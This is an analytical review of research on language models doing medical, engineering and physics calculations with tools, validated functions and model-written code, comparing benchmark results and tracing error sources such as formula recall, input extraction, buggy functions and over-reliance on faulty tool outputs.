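A validated function provides the correct rule, a computer to carry it out, and code that someone has already tested. The River Falls experiment changed all three together, on a single road. Larger tests in medicine, engineering and physics make it easier to judge each one separately. In the medical tests, most of the benefit comes from having the correct rule. Letting a computer do the arithmetic adds less, and testing the code beforehand matters much more for weak models than for strong ones.

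### Forty-eight medical calculations

Like engineers, doctors put measurements into formulas, in their case to get a score or a dose. In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 48 kinds of medical calculation and found that about a third of its 212 answers were wrong. They then ran 10,000 trials with agents built on GPT and LLaMa models. The agents worked unaided, with retrieval, with a code interpreter or with OpenMedCalc, a set of purpose-built calculators.

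With the calculators, wrong answers fell from 64 percent to 4.8 percent for the GPT-based agents and from 88 percent to 16 percent for the LLaMa-based ones. The calculators also did better than either retrieval or a code interpreter alone, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*

That ranking does not show which feature of the calculators mattered. Retrieval alone provides only the rule, and a code interpreter alone does only the arithmetic, so in each case the model has to supply the other part. A purpose-built calculator provides both, and could beat the other two methods for that reason alone, even if its code had not been carefully tested.

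The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. The GPT-based agents' error rate fell from 64 to 4.8 percent, a 13-fold reduction. Someone who already used ChatGPT, which got a third of its answers wrong, would have seen about a sevenfold reduction. The team's summary, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, gives accuracy with the calculators as over 95 percent, but only the GPT-based agents reached that level. The LLaMa-based agents were right 84 percent of the time. Both used the same calculators, so the difference must come from how the models chose them, filled in their inputs or reported their results.

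The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their unaided error rates are little evidence of how current models perform. The 10,000 trials cover only 48 tasks, an average of 208 trials each, so they measure performance on those tasks precisely but are weaker evidence about other calculations.

### The formula, the arithmetic and the tested code

Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, came closer to separating the three. They used MedCalc-Bench Verified, a public test with 1,100 patient cases, 20 for each of 55 medical calculators. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, answered every case five times under each condition. The conditions differed in whether the model received the formula, whether it received the correct inputs or had to find them in the patient's notes, and what did the arithmetic.

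The team also had hand-written functions for 22 of the calculators. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 440 cases that those functions cover.

| Formula | Inputs | What does the arithmetic | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not supplied | Supplied | The model | 42.6 | 55.7 |
| Supplied | Supplied | The model | 83.6 | 91.5 |
| Supplied | Supplied | Model-written code | 84.2 | 98.6 |
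| In the function | Supplied | Hand-written function | 100 | 100 |
| Not supplied | Model finds them | Model-written code | 39.6 | 57.6 |
| In the function | Model finds them | Hand-written function | 97.1 | 97.5 |

For the 32B model, supplying the formula added 36 percentage points, letting the model write code added 7, and replacing that code with a tested function added another 1.4. The 36 points are probably an overestimate of the formula's effect, because the model without the formula also received at most 250 words of the notes. In a related comparison, a longer extract alone added 4 to 12 points.

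The 7B model gained 16 points from the tested functions but almost nothing from writing code. Writing code requires the model to produce a working program, and 6.7 percent of the 7B model's attempts on the full test gave no valid answer, compared with 0.7 percent for the 32B model. A third model, Mistral-7B, scored 31 percent with code and 39 percent without it on the full test.

Across all 1,100 cases, code improved the 32B model's score from 83.5 to 90.5 percent. Cases that use the same calculator tend to succeed or fail together, so Ocampo Osorio and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole calculators instead of single cases. The 95 percent interval for the improvement is 0.5 to 14.6 points. The 7B model improved by 3.3 points, with an interval of −3.5 to 10.4, so code may have made no difference for that model.

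In the last two rows of the table, tested functions score 97.5 percent and model-written code scores 57.6. The functions contain the formulas, whereas the model writing code had to supply them from memory. Errors in finding the inputs lowered the functions' score by only 2.5 points, so most of the 40-point gap probably comes from the missing formulas. A function's list of required inputs may also make those inputs easier to find.

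The functions' main weakness is that they don't cover the other 660 cases, so they can score at most 40 percent on the full test. When given the formula and the inputs, the 32B model wrote code that got about 85 percent of those 660 right. Using the functions where they exist and model-written code elsewhere gave 91.1 percent with the 32B model and 81.6 percent with the 7B model, better than any single method. The covered cases may be easier, since none of the 22 functions computes a score from a table of bands, such as points for each range of blood pressure, and picking the neighbouring band was a common error in model-written code.

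A score of 100 percent means the functions reproduce the test's reference answers, which come from the calculators. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found a problem with the version, use or coefficients of 16 of the 55 formulas. Current guidelines have replaced four of them outright, but the test still counts the old result as correct.

Supplying the correct rule was also difficult. When the team checked the 55 formula descriptions it had prepared for the models, 28 were wrong or incomplete, and 10 could not have produced the reference answer. The researchers corrected them and reran the test. The published scores therefore show how well models perform when given the right page without errors, which is better input than most retrieval systems will supply.

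### Open-book answers and faulty calculators

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, tested a more realistic version of the task on the same 1,100 cases. The model had to find the inputs in the patient's notes itself, but received the calculator's specification, which included the formula or scoring table and the input units. This "open-book" prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9 to 81.5 percent. On a sample of 275 cases, the related model GLM-4.7 improved from 36.0 to 85.5 percent. Adding detailed instructions for working through each case made little further difference.

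When the prompt included the formula, GLM-4.6V made almost no errors from misremembering it. Its remaining errors were mostly wrong inputs and imprecise arithmetic. In one calculation without tools, GLM-4.7 gave 0.9938⁵³ as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192, which is only 0.7 percent too high but can combine with other small errors. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that recalling formulas accounts for about 30 percentage points of the test's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the inputs for 3 to 5. The three rank in the same order in the Qwen results.

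GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model, used web search and tools to solve 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had got wrong with the open-book prompt and the extra instructions. Of the other 58, Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 29 to the model and 19 to faults in the test, and considers 10 ambiguous. Nobody ran GPT-5.2-Thinking on the cases that GLM-4.6V had solved, but if it solved all of them, its overall accuracy would be 94.7 percent.

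The "open-book" specifications came from the calculators' own Python code and its documentation rather than a manual. The prompt always contained the right specification, whereas a search can miss it. Both GLM models could also run Python, although their instructions did not mention it. The results therefore show how much correct rules help a model that may be able to execute them, and do not measure ordinary retrieval.

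The same study shows that hand-written functions are not necessarily validated. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the test's official calculators, which researchers had published at a leading AI conference. In one calculator, a programmer had typed `liver_diease` for `liver_disease`, so the function found no value for liver disease and gave patients who had it no points for it. It ran without an error message and returned a plausible score that was too low. One test case with a patient who had liver disease would have exposed the mistake.

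Language models can also write such functions in advance. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns a retrieved rule into a function, which software then runs on eight examples. This gives people a chance to catch a wrong function before it is used, but eight examples may not test every branch of a complicated rule. Another system, AgentMD, extracts risk calculators from medical papers. The review of medical agents reports that its calculating logic was correct 87.6 percent of the time.

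### A hundred engineering equations

The study behind the pipe question, by Kodathala and Vunnam, is about engineering and has no hand-written functions for particular procedures. Six models from late 2025 answered 100 questions whose equations require repeated approximation. In one condition they gave the number directly. In the other they wrote the equation and a first guess, and a standard solver found the answer by Newton's method, which improves a guess x with

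new x = x − f(x)/f′(x)

where f(x) is the equation rearranged to equal zero and f′(x) is its slope. For the pipe, one step takes a guess of 0.02 to 0.01946, very close to the true friction factor of 0.01947.

The mean relative error was 1.00, or 100 percent, for direct answers and 0.257 with the solver. The average hides large differences between fields:

| Field | Questions | Direct answer | With solver |
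|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 16 | 5.098 | 0.353 |
| Chemical engineering | 12 | 0.457 | 0.387 |
| Thermodynamics | 16 | 0.389 | 0.390 |
| Orbital mechanics | 16 | 0.301 | 0.273 |
| Heat transfer | 11 | 0.272 | 0.166 |
| Structural engineering | 13 | 0.223 | 0.128 |
| Fluid mechanics | 16 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

Electronics accounts for about 77 percent of the error in the direct answers. Without it, the mean relative error would be 0.28 for direct answers and 0.24 with the solver, a reduction of 16 percent instead of the reported 74.

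The explanation for the electronics result does not hold up. All 16 questions ask for the voltage across a diode in a simple circuit. Kodathala and Vunnam point out that the current through a diode rises exponentially with the voltage, so a small error in voltage becomes an enormous error in current. But the questions ask for the voltage, and the voltage hardly changes when the current does. The sample question has a 5-volt source, a 1,000-ohm resistor, a saturation current of 10⁻¹⁴ amperes and a thermal voltage of 0.026 volts. Subtracting the diode's voltage from the source gives a current of about 0.0043 amperes, so

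V = 0.026 × ln(0.0043/10⁻¹⁴) = 0.6965 volts

Electronics students learn to assume 0.7 volts for a silicon diode, which is within 1 percent of the correct answer here. Doubling the source to 10 volts raises the answer only to 0.716 volts. Across the full range of circuits the paper describes, with the same thermal voltage, the answer stays between about 0.46 and 0.84 volts. A model that always answered "0.7" would never be off by more than about 51 percent, yet the reported average error is 510 percent.

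Something other than sensitivity must therefore have caused the errors. The models may have reported a different quantity from the one requested, or some of the reference answers may be wrong. In the sample question, for example, the voltage across the resistor is 4.30 volts, and answering with that figure would give a relative error of 5.2, close to the average across the models. Determining the cause would require the models' individual answers.

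The set-up also put direct answers at a disadvantage. The prompt required a bare number in a fixed format, with no room to write out steps. Reasoning at length can improve results considerably, and it raised GPT-5.4 mini's score on examination problems by 10 points. Rounding also favoured the solver. The reference answers and the solver's results have three decimal places, while direct answers could have three significant figures. The pipe's reference value is therefore 0.019, so a model that correctly answered 0.0195 would be scored as having an error of 2.6 percent, while the solver's 0.019 would have none. In fluid mechanics the two methods differ by only 0.6 percentage points, which rounding alone could explain.

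The published solver has a more basic flaw. It stops when its guess is within 0.0001 of the reference answer, whereas a normal solver stops when its guesses stop changing. It therefore could not work on a question whose answer nobody knew, and it could stop by accident as it passed the right value on the way to a wrong one. For the pipe, the correct friction factor differs by 0.0005 from its rounded reference value, so the solver would find the answer in a few steps and then continue to its limit of 1,000. The paper reports that 63 to 74 percent of the solutions finished within 15 steps, which is hard to reconcile with this rule because only about one correct answer in five would lie within 0.0001 of its rounded value. The results may have come from code that differs from the published version.

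Even with this help, the average error was still 26 percent. Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the largest errors to equations the models set up wrongly. In thermodynamics, the solver made no difference overall, partly because models sometimes wrote the equation for gases incorrectly or started from a physically impossible guess. A solver cannot correct a wrong equation, just as a calculator did not change the marks for choosing formulas in the heat-shield problems.

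### Programs that call a tested solver

Model-written code can call an existing library for part of the calculation. In Liu, Geng and colleagues' *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025), the model writes a short program that describes a beam, and OpenSeesPy, an established structural analysis library, calculates the forces at the beam's supports. Llama-3.3 70B analysed eight kinds of beam with the load at different positions, 500 times for each position.

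Without the library, the model was right 87 percent of the time for a single point load on a beam with a support at each end, and about 75 percent of the time with a second load. Accuracy dropped sharply when part of the beam extended past its last support and carried some of the load, falling below 10 percent in one arrangement. With the library, accuracy was at least 99 percent in every arrangement.

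This result depended on the agent's prompt as well as the library. The prompt included a complete worked example, shorter examples of individual commands, a sequence of reasoning steps and rules about the layout of the code. Liu and colleagues removed these one at a time and tested the agent on three new beams. Without the complete example, it got none of them right, because its programs had missing or misplaced parts and failed to run. Without the shorter examples, accuracy on the three beams was 2.6, 29.6 and 62.3 percent. The model working without the library had no comparable worked example, so the experiment does not separate the library's contribution to the improvement from that of the examples. A current model would probably need less instruction, since this one was already modest by the standards of 2025.

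The few remaining errors were in the description of the beam. Sometimes the model stretched a load over too great a length, and sometimes it added a support under the free end. The second error can be dangerous. Suppose a 10-metre beam has supports at its left end and its middle, and a 10 kN load hangs from the free right end. Taking moments about the left end, where R is the upward force from the middle support:

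R × 5 = 10 × 10, so R = 20 kN

The middle support pushes up with 20 kN, so the left support must hold the beam down with 10 kN. If the program adds a support under the load, the library correctly calculates that the new support carries all 10 kN and the other two carry nothing. An engineer who relied on that result would see no need to anchor the left end, and the real beam would lift off its support.

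Analysing a beam takes only a short program, but for longer procedures some developers prefer to write the functions themselves. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026) describes a system for studying simulated fluid flow that uses purpose-built functions for multi-step procedures because generated scripts handle them unreliably. One function extracts the velocities near a surface and computes the standard measures of how far the surface slows the flow. The claim that generated scripts are unreliable is given as a reason for a design choice, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

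### Ready-made checks against written ones

A model that can write code may also be able to write its own checks. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rules to Tools*, tested whether supplying ready-made checks helps such a model. The task was to repair faulty scientific programs rather than answer a single numerical question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received each program with a written description of checks that a correct version should pass, such as whether a simulated temperature matches the value the task sets at a boundary. It could always run Python, so it could write the checks itself from the description. In half of the attempts, it could also run a finished version of the checks with a single command.

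| Tasks | Written checks only | With ready-made checks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tasks new to the checks' developers | 26 of 30 repaired | 29 of 30 repaired |
| 12 tasks from an earlier comparison | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| 5 tasks used in developing the checks | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 12 tasks on partial differential equations | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The lead of 29 to 26 is too small to establish an advantage for the ready-made checks. The model attempted each of the 15 tasks twice under each condition. Three tasks went better with the checks, one went better without them, and 11 had equal results. If the checks made no difference, the probability of a split at least as uneven as three to one among the four tasks that differed would be 2 × (4 + 1)/16 = 0.625. The largest lead, 7 to 3, comes from tasks that the developers had worked with while building the checks, so the checks may have suited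 those tasks unusually well.

Even where the ready-made checks seemed to help, the reason is unclear. On one molecular simulation task, the model repaired the program in both attempts with the checks and in neither attempt without them. But the faulty program had passed all five checks at the start, so they did not reveal the fault, which the model found later with ordinary Python.

Ning and colleagues also tested how well their checks detected faults. For seven of the tasks, the checks accepted every correct program, in 28 evaluations, and caught all seven faults the researchers had planted, but they flagged only one of the seven faulty programs that the model had to repair. Planted faults are easy to catch when the person who plants them knows what the check measures. CrossTraffic's perfect score on generated inputs has a similar weakness.

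With ready-made checks, the model wrote 31 percent less text on the differential equation tasks, presumably because it had less checking code to write. On the 15 new tasks, programs that used the checks took 87 percent more processor time. The study did not record how long people spent preparing the checks, which could be the largest cost for a firm with many procedures.

### Tests on late-2026 models

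The strongest current models can do advanced calculations with code they write themselves. In *TheoPhysEval*, from October 2026, five agents attempted 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. They could write and run programs both times, so the test compares model-written code with and without access to documents.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
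|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Web search raised the average number of problems solved by 0.6 out of 50. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so the small difference suggests that the models had memorised much of the literature. They may not have memorised a firm's internal standards or a regional manual that few websites reproduce. Each agent ran only once in each condition, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance.

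Documents sometimes caused errors. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used its starting values instead of the ones in the question, a mistake it did not make without web search. On another, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took formulas from a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime and applied them unchanged to a four-dimensional problem. But GPT-6 Astra solved two problems with web search that it wrongly rejected as impossible without it.

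In one problem that resembles engineering work, fluid flows over a flat plate at a Reynolds number of 160,000, and the agent must find the spacing of the disturbances that first develop near the surface. The expected solution is to simulate the flow in three dimensions, extract the velocities at a given height and measure the pattern. GPT-6 Astra solved it with web search available. This agent cost an average of $2.33 per problem. A library of validated functions is unlikely to include one for such a specific question, so the alternative to model-written code would be an expert's own program.

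If the 50 problems are a fair sample of their kind, a score of 49 means the true success rate could be anywhere from about 89 percent to almost 100. The test did not include a condition where agents worked without code or one where they had validated functions, so it cannot show how much running programs helped or whether validated functions would have prevented the remaining errors.

*PHYRD*, another physics test from October 2026, did compare models with and without tools. Four of the five models completed more of its 43 problems, which change the assumptions of a published theory, when they had tools, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted.

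## Errors that remain when a function does the calculating

A function call can still go wrong before or after the calculation, and the function itself may contain a mistake, especially if another model wrote it. Researchers have measured how often most of these errors occur, mainly in medicine and structural engineering, and have tested several ways to reduce them.

### Choosing the function

Suppose an engineer asks what pump would move water through the 100 m pipe into a tank 5 m higher. A model that calls only the friction function gets 0.294 m, which is the correct friction loss. But the pump must also lift the water 5 m, so it needs to supply at least 5.29 m of head. Checking the friction function's inputs cannot catch this error, because the model left out a calculation.

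In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of choice in medicine. They gave 23 models 118 vaguely worded requests that called for medical calculators without naming them. One request describes a patient with chest pain and asks about overall severity, heart risk and the risk of kidney injury from a later procedure. The reference answer uses four scores. The models had to choose the scores, query a hospital database for the patient's data and compute the results. They could search the web and run Python, but had no ready-made calculators.

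| Model | Needed calculators chosen | Needed inputs found | Results correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 53.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 55.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| CalcMate-4B | 57.0% | 71.1% | 15.0% |

Many of the other models chose only about 30 percent of the needed calculators. All of these models are at least about a year old. The results may understate their ability, because GPT-5 drafted the reference sequences of calculators, which people then reviewed, and a doctor could reasonably use a different calculator for the same purpose.

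CalcMate-4B is a version of Qwen3-4B trained further on 1,000 artificial scenarios that showed it how to plan the calculations, look up each rule and run code. The training nearly tripled the share of needed calculators that the model chose, but only 15 percent of its results were correct.

Searching a library of functions can also narrow the choice. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a search model to select ten candidates from 2,164 medical calculators and had GPT-4 pick one. GPT-4 picked the right calculator for 82.3 percent of 350 multiple-choice questions, compared with 72.3 percent for the search model's first result. The final answers were right 87.7 percent of the time, so the system must have answered at least 19 questions correctly with the wrong calculator, which can easily happen when there are only a few answer options but is much less likely when an engineer asks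 for a number.

### Turning written rules into functions

A large standard can contain hundreds of procedures, and writing a function for each by hand takes a long time. A language model can write the functions in advance from the text of the standard, but any mistakes it makes become part of the software.

Zhong, Luo and colleagues, in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, measured this for the same 55 medical calculators and 1,100 patient cases that other researchers used to compare formulas, code and hand-written functions. Their system works as follows:

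1. Software searches medical websites for the calculator's rule, and a model turns the results into a specification of the inputs, formula, conditions and output.
2. GPT-5.5 writes a Python function from the specification.
3. Software runs the function on eight solved examples and returns any errors to GPT-5.5, which can revise the function up to four times.
4. For each new patient, a small model that the team trained for this task extracts the inputs from the notes, and the stored function calculates the answer.

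The system got 86.73 percent of the cases right, while the same small model got 69.46 percent right when it answered without a function. Further tests used functions from other models and functions that GPT-5.5 wrote without retrieval or repair, to see how much the functions' quality mattered.

| How the model wrote the functions | Correct when given the right inputs | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
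| GPT-5.5, without retrieval or repair | 74.45% | 73.27% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, with retrieval and repair | 84.45% | 76.18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, with retrieval and repair | 89.00% | 82.82% |
| GPT-5.5, with retrieval and repair | 94.91% | 86.73% |

Functions written without retrieval or repair improved the final score by less than 4 points over using no function. They did the arithmetic correctly, but a quarter of their results were wrong even with the right inputs. Most of the 17-point gain therefore depended on getting the rules right. The experiment does not show whether retrieval or repair contributed more.

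Repair may also have fitted the functions to the test's own conventions, since the eight examples came from the same collection as the test cases. A repaired function could match how the test rounds numbers or counts days, or even reproduce one of its outdated formulas. This would matter less for an engineering manual, because the aim is to follow the manual, and its worked examples could serve as the solved cases.

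A stored function may not be more accurate than code written for each case. Zhong and colleagues cite another study in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and ran code for the same test and scored 86.24 percent, practically the same as the stored functions. The advantage of stored functions is that people can inspect them before use. Writing all 55 took only 147 calls to GPT-5.5, so an engineering firm's main cost would probably be checking them.

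### Hydrocortisone read as cortisone

One of the remaining mistakes was in a function that converts doses of one steroid to another. The patient was taking 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, and the question asked for the equivalent dose of dexamethasone. The function identified the drug roughly like this:

```python
if "cortisone" in drug:
    source = "cortisone"
elif "hydrocortisone" in drug:
    source = "hydrocortisone"
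```

The word "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", so the first condition is always true for it and the second never runs. The function therefore used the conversion for cortisone, in which 25 mg is equivalent to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone:

162.935 × 0.75/25 = 4.89 mg

The reference answer is 6.03 mg, so the result was 19 percent too low. (The usual equivalence, 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, gives 6.11 mg, so the reference appears to use a rounded conversion factor.) A pipe function could make the same mistake if it checked for "iron" before "galvanised iron" and returned the roughness of cast iron.

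Eight random examples can easily miss such a bug. If a mistake affects a share s of cases, the probability that all n examples miss it is

(1 − s)^n

A mistake that affects 10 percent of cases has a 0.9⁸ = 0.43 probability of not appearing in eight random examples. Catching it 95 percent of the time would take 29. Choosing the examples deliberately works better, since one example for each steroid would have exposed this bug. The team chose examples that covered every input for the extraction model, but tested the functions on random ones.

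Jin and colleagues also found more mistakes when they used harder tests. A language model had written their calculators from the abstracts of medical papers, and people checked 100 of them, half from the most cited papers and half chosen at random. The calculators gave the right result for 91.6 percent of 500 sets of inputs that GPT-4 generated, and for 84.0 percent of 100 sets that people wrote, including many close to a boundary in the rules. The sets written by people cover only ten calculators, so part of the difference may be due to chance. But engineering procedures have many boundaries of this kind, such as the limits of laminar and turbulent flow, and a test suite that avoids them will make a function look more reliable than it is.

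### Inputs taken from ordinary language

Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of their system's 146 wrong answers to extraction errors and 66 to the functions. Given the right inputs, however, the functions fail on 5.09 percent of the 1,100 cases, or 56. At least 10 of the 66 errors must therefore have another cause, such as a correct value that reached the function in a different format.

One extraction error involved the HEART score, which estimates heart risk in patients with chest pain. The notes listed diabetes, high blood pressure and atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but not high cholesterol itself. The model therefore counted two risk factors instead of three, and the function returned a score of 4 instead of 5. The function applied its rule correctly, and no range check could have caught the mistake, because "no high cholesterol" is a valid input.

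The model extracted 97.47 percent of the individual inputs correctly. The 55 calculators have 328 inputs between them and 20 cases each, so a case needs 328/55 = 5.96 inputs on average. If errors were independent, the probability of getting all the inputs for a case right would be about

0.9747^5.96 = 0.86

About 156 of the 1,100 cases would then have at least one wrong input. The team counted only 80, which would leave 93 percent of the cases without an extraction error. One explanation is that errors cluster, for instance because an unclear note leads to several mistakes. The total number of wrong inputs should be about 166, or about two for each of the 80 cases.

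However, the 80 cases include only those with a wrong final answer, and some wrong inputs don't change the answer. In the HEART score, three or more risk factors count as 2 points, so missing one out of four makes no difference. The test's grading can also hide small errors. The original version, described in *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), accepts answers within 5 percent for most formulas. The share of cases with every input right is therefore below 93 percent.

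A model is more likely to get at least one input wrong when a function has more of them. With the same accuracy on each input and independent errors, a model would get all 11 inputs of the two-lane highway function right 75 percent of the time. Some of the medical scores have as many as 31 inputs, and the model would get all of those right 45 percent of the time.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that a single wrong input that still fits the schema raised the rate of wrong answers by 22.0 percentage points overall, and by 44.7 points when the call ran without an error message. An error message probably reduces the effect by giving the model a chance to correct the input.

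Clear descriptions of the inputs help the extraction model. When Zhong and colleagues removed the schema and the three solved examples from its prompt, the final score fell from 86.73 to 79.18 percent. Replacing their specially trained model with the ordinary version lowered the score to 83.73 percent. But a schema can exclude useful information, as in the "reading gap" that Tamaru and Ran found in their highway experiment.

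When a model retries a failed call, the new call may run without answering the user's question. Tsay, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing Tool Calls Using Post-tool Execution Reflection and RAG*, gave 11 models 772 failed commands for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers. For six of the models, retrieving relevant documents increased the share of repaired commands that ran. In a small sample that people checked by hand, 36 percent of the repairs made with documents answered the user's question, while 21 percent ran but did not answer it at all. There is the same risk when a model adjusts an engineering input to pass a rule check, because the function may then run without answering the engineer's question.

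### Missing information

If a question does not give the pipe's roughness, a model can ask for it, decline to calculate or guess. Jin and colleagues found wrong assumptions about missing values when they applied 16 of their calculators to notes from a hospital emergency department. Doctors reviewed the five patients with the highest estimated risk for each calculator, 80 pairs in all. Where the calculator suited the patient at least partly, they judged the calculation correct in 52.3 percent of cases and partly correct in another 28.5 percent. The two lowest-rated calculators did badly because of wrong assumptions about missing information. Because these patients were chosen for their high estimates, the sample may contain an unusual number of errors that exaggerate risk.

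A schema can also build in such assumptions. In their extraction prompt, Zhong and colleagues tell the model to leave an unsupported value empty, but to enter "false" for a yes-or-no condition that is absent. This is often reasonable in medicine, since doctors tend to record important conditions. But if an inspection report doesn't mention corrosion, the inspector may simply not have checked for it.

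*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed engineering test of whether models ask questions or decline to answer. The test has 150 structural engineering tasks in three equal groups. The first group gives complete written requests. The second gives requests with problems such as missing data, conflicting requirements or impossible values. The third supplies a drawing or a computer-aided design file. In each task, the model describes a structure, such as a beam or a frame, and established software calculates the forces and movements.

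Each model attempted every task three times, and an attempt succeeded only if it passed all the required checks. Software compared each joint and member of the structure with a reference, and usually required the calculated results to match within 1 percent. When the right response was to stop, the model earned credit only if it also asked for the missing information or explained the problem. Otherwise, a crash would have counted as a correct response.

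| Model | Complete requests | Requests with problems | Asked when needed | Withheld analysis when needed | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 97.3% | 90.0% | 92.9% | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.3% | 85.3% | 98.0% | 100% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |
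| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.3% | 76.0% | 97.0% | 97.1% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.3% | 80.7% | 93.9% | 98.0% | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.0% | 88.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 13.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 50.0% | 72.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 33.3% |
| All models | 82.9% | 82.6% | 95.8% | 97.9% | 53.2% |

The models nearly always asked or stopped when they should, but often failed another part of the task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed every check on asking and stopping, yet completed only 84.7 percent of the requests with problems. In Yang and Wang's test, however, the same model accepted all 20 impossible beams. It was probably less cautious there because missing data and contradictions are visible in the request, whereas a model can discover that a beam will collapse only by comparing the load with a calculated limit. The system Qin and colleagues built also checks the structure before any analysis and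 blocks the analysis if, for example, a load definition is invalid.

GLM-5.2's lead on requests with problems deserves some caution because GLM-5.2 itself judged the checks on a response's wording, and nobody has compared its judgments with those of engineers. These checks were the first to fail in 96 of the 235 failed attempts on requests with problems, but in only 9 of the 231 on complete requests.

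The calculation itself was rarely the problem in those 231 failures. In 127 of them, the first mismatch with the reference was in the model's structure. In another 85, the model produced no usable structure. The calculated forces and movements were the first mismatch in only 8. The comparison is strict and can reject a valid alternative, such as a beam described as two connected pieces instead of one, so some of the 127 may not be real engineering errors.

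The models needed more than access to the software to get good results. With only general guidance, they produced a structure in 87.0 percent of attempts, but it matched the reference in 25.0 percent, and they fulfilled 22.0 percent of the complete requests. The full system, which adds guidance for particular types of structure and further checks, reached 82.9 percent. Because the system changes several things at once, the test does not show which change helped most.

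The results also varied between attempts. With the full system, only 67.3 percent of the pairings of a model with a complete request succeeded in all three attempts, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

When nobody can supply a missing value, the model can call the function once for each end of the plausible range. For a pipe of unknown material, smooth plastic gives a head loss of 0.272 m and cast iron 0.368 m. If the same pump suits both, the missing value doesn't affect the choice of pump.

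### Results that no longer match

Errors can also arise between calls that are each correct. Suppose the engineer has the head loss for the 0.15 m pipe and asks what would happen with a 0.10 m pipe carrying the same flow. The water must now move at 1.5 m/s instead of 0.667 m/s. This raises the Reynolds number to 150,000 and changes the friction factor to 0.0191:

h = 0.0191 × (100/0.10) × 1.5²/(2 × 9.81) = 2.19 m

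A model that updates only the diameter and reuses the old speed and friction factor gets 0.44 m, a fifth of the correct value. The head-loss function works correctly and all its inputs are within their limits, but the model did not repeat the earlier steps before calling it. The models in the River Falls experiment made similar mistakes, sometimes skipping steps or losing track of previous results.

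A single function for the whole calculation prevents this. For longer procedures, software can track which results depend on which inputs. The system by Qin and colleagues stores each structure, its checks and its results as linked records, and later steps use these records instead of numbers from the conversation. If the structure changes, the software saves a new version, so an engineer can see which version a result belongs to.

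This record-keeping is sensible, but the benchmark did not test it separately. Qin and colleagues also ran the same engineering tools with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, instead of their own coordinating software. With GLM-5.2, OpenClaw fulfilled 96.7 percent of the complete requests, compared with 97.3 percent for their system, though OpenClaw took almost twice as long. The tools and engineering guidance therefore probably contribute more to success than the software that coordinates them.

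### Wrong values that look normal

A function with a bug like the one for steroids returns a wrong number without an error message. The language model is then the last check before the user sees the answer, and models often miss such errors.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, simulated a broken calculator by giving five models 300 arithmetic problems along with results that had a wrong digit, size or sign. The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it. A warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 percent when the model wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 86 to 89 percent.

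Newer models still make this mistake. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models run code to solve 300 problems, each requiring a single operation such as a division or a logarithm. The researchers changed the size of the code's output by 1 to 100 percent and reversed its sign in half of the problems. On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5 percent of the time. They did so 24.5 percent of the time even when the altered number was 2 to 100 times too large or too small.

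Muse Glimmer-30B repeated 4.9 percent of the altered numbers, Gemini 3.7 Flash 8.3 percent, GPT-5.4 mini 48.8 percent and GPT-5.4 nano 60.4 percent. Both GPT models could solve about 93 percent of the problems without a tool. None of the 14 models is among the strongest of late 2026. The researchers tested four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, only with altered web search results, and these models repeated roughly half of the false facts.

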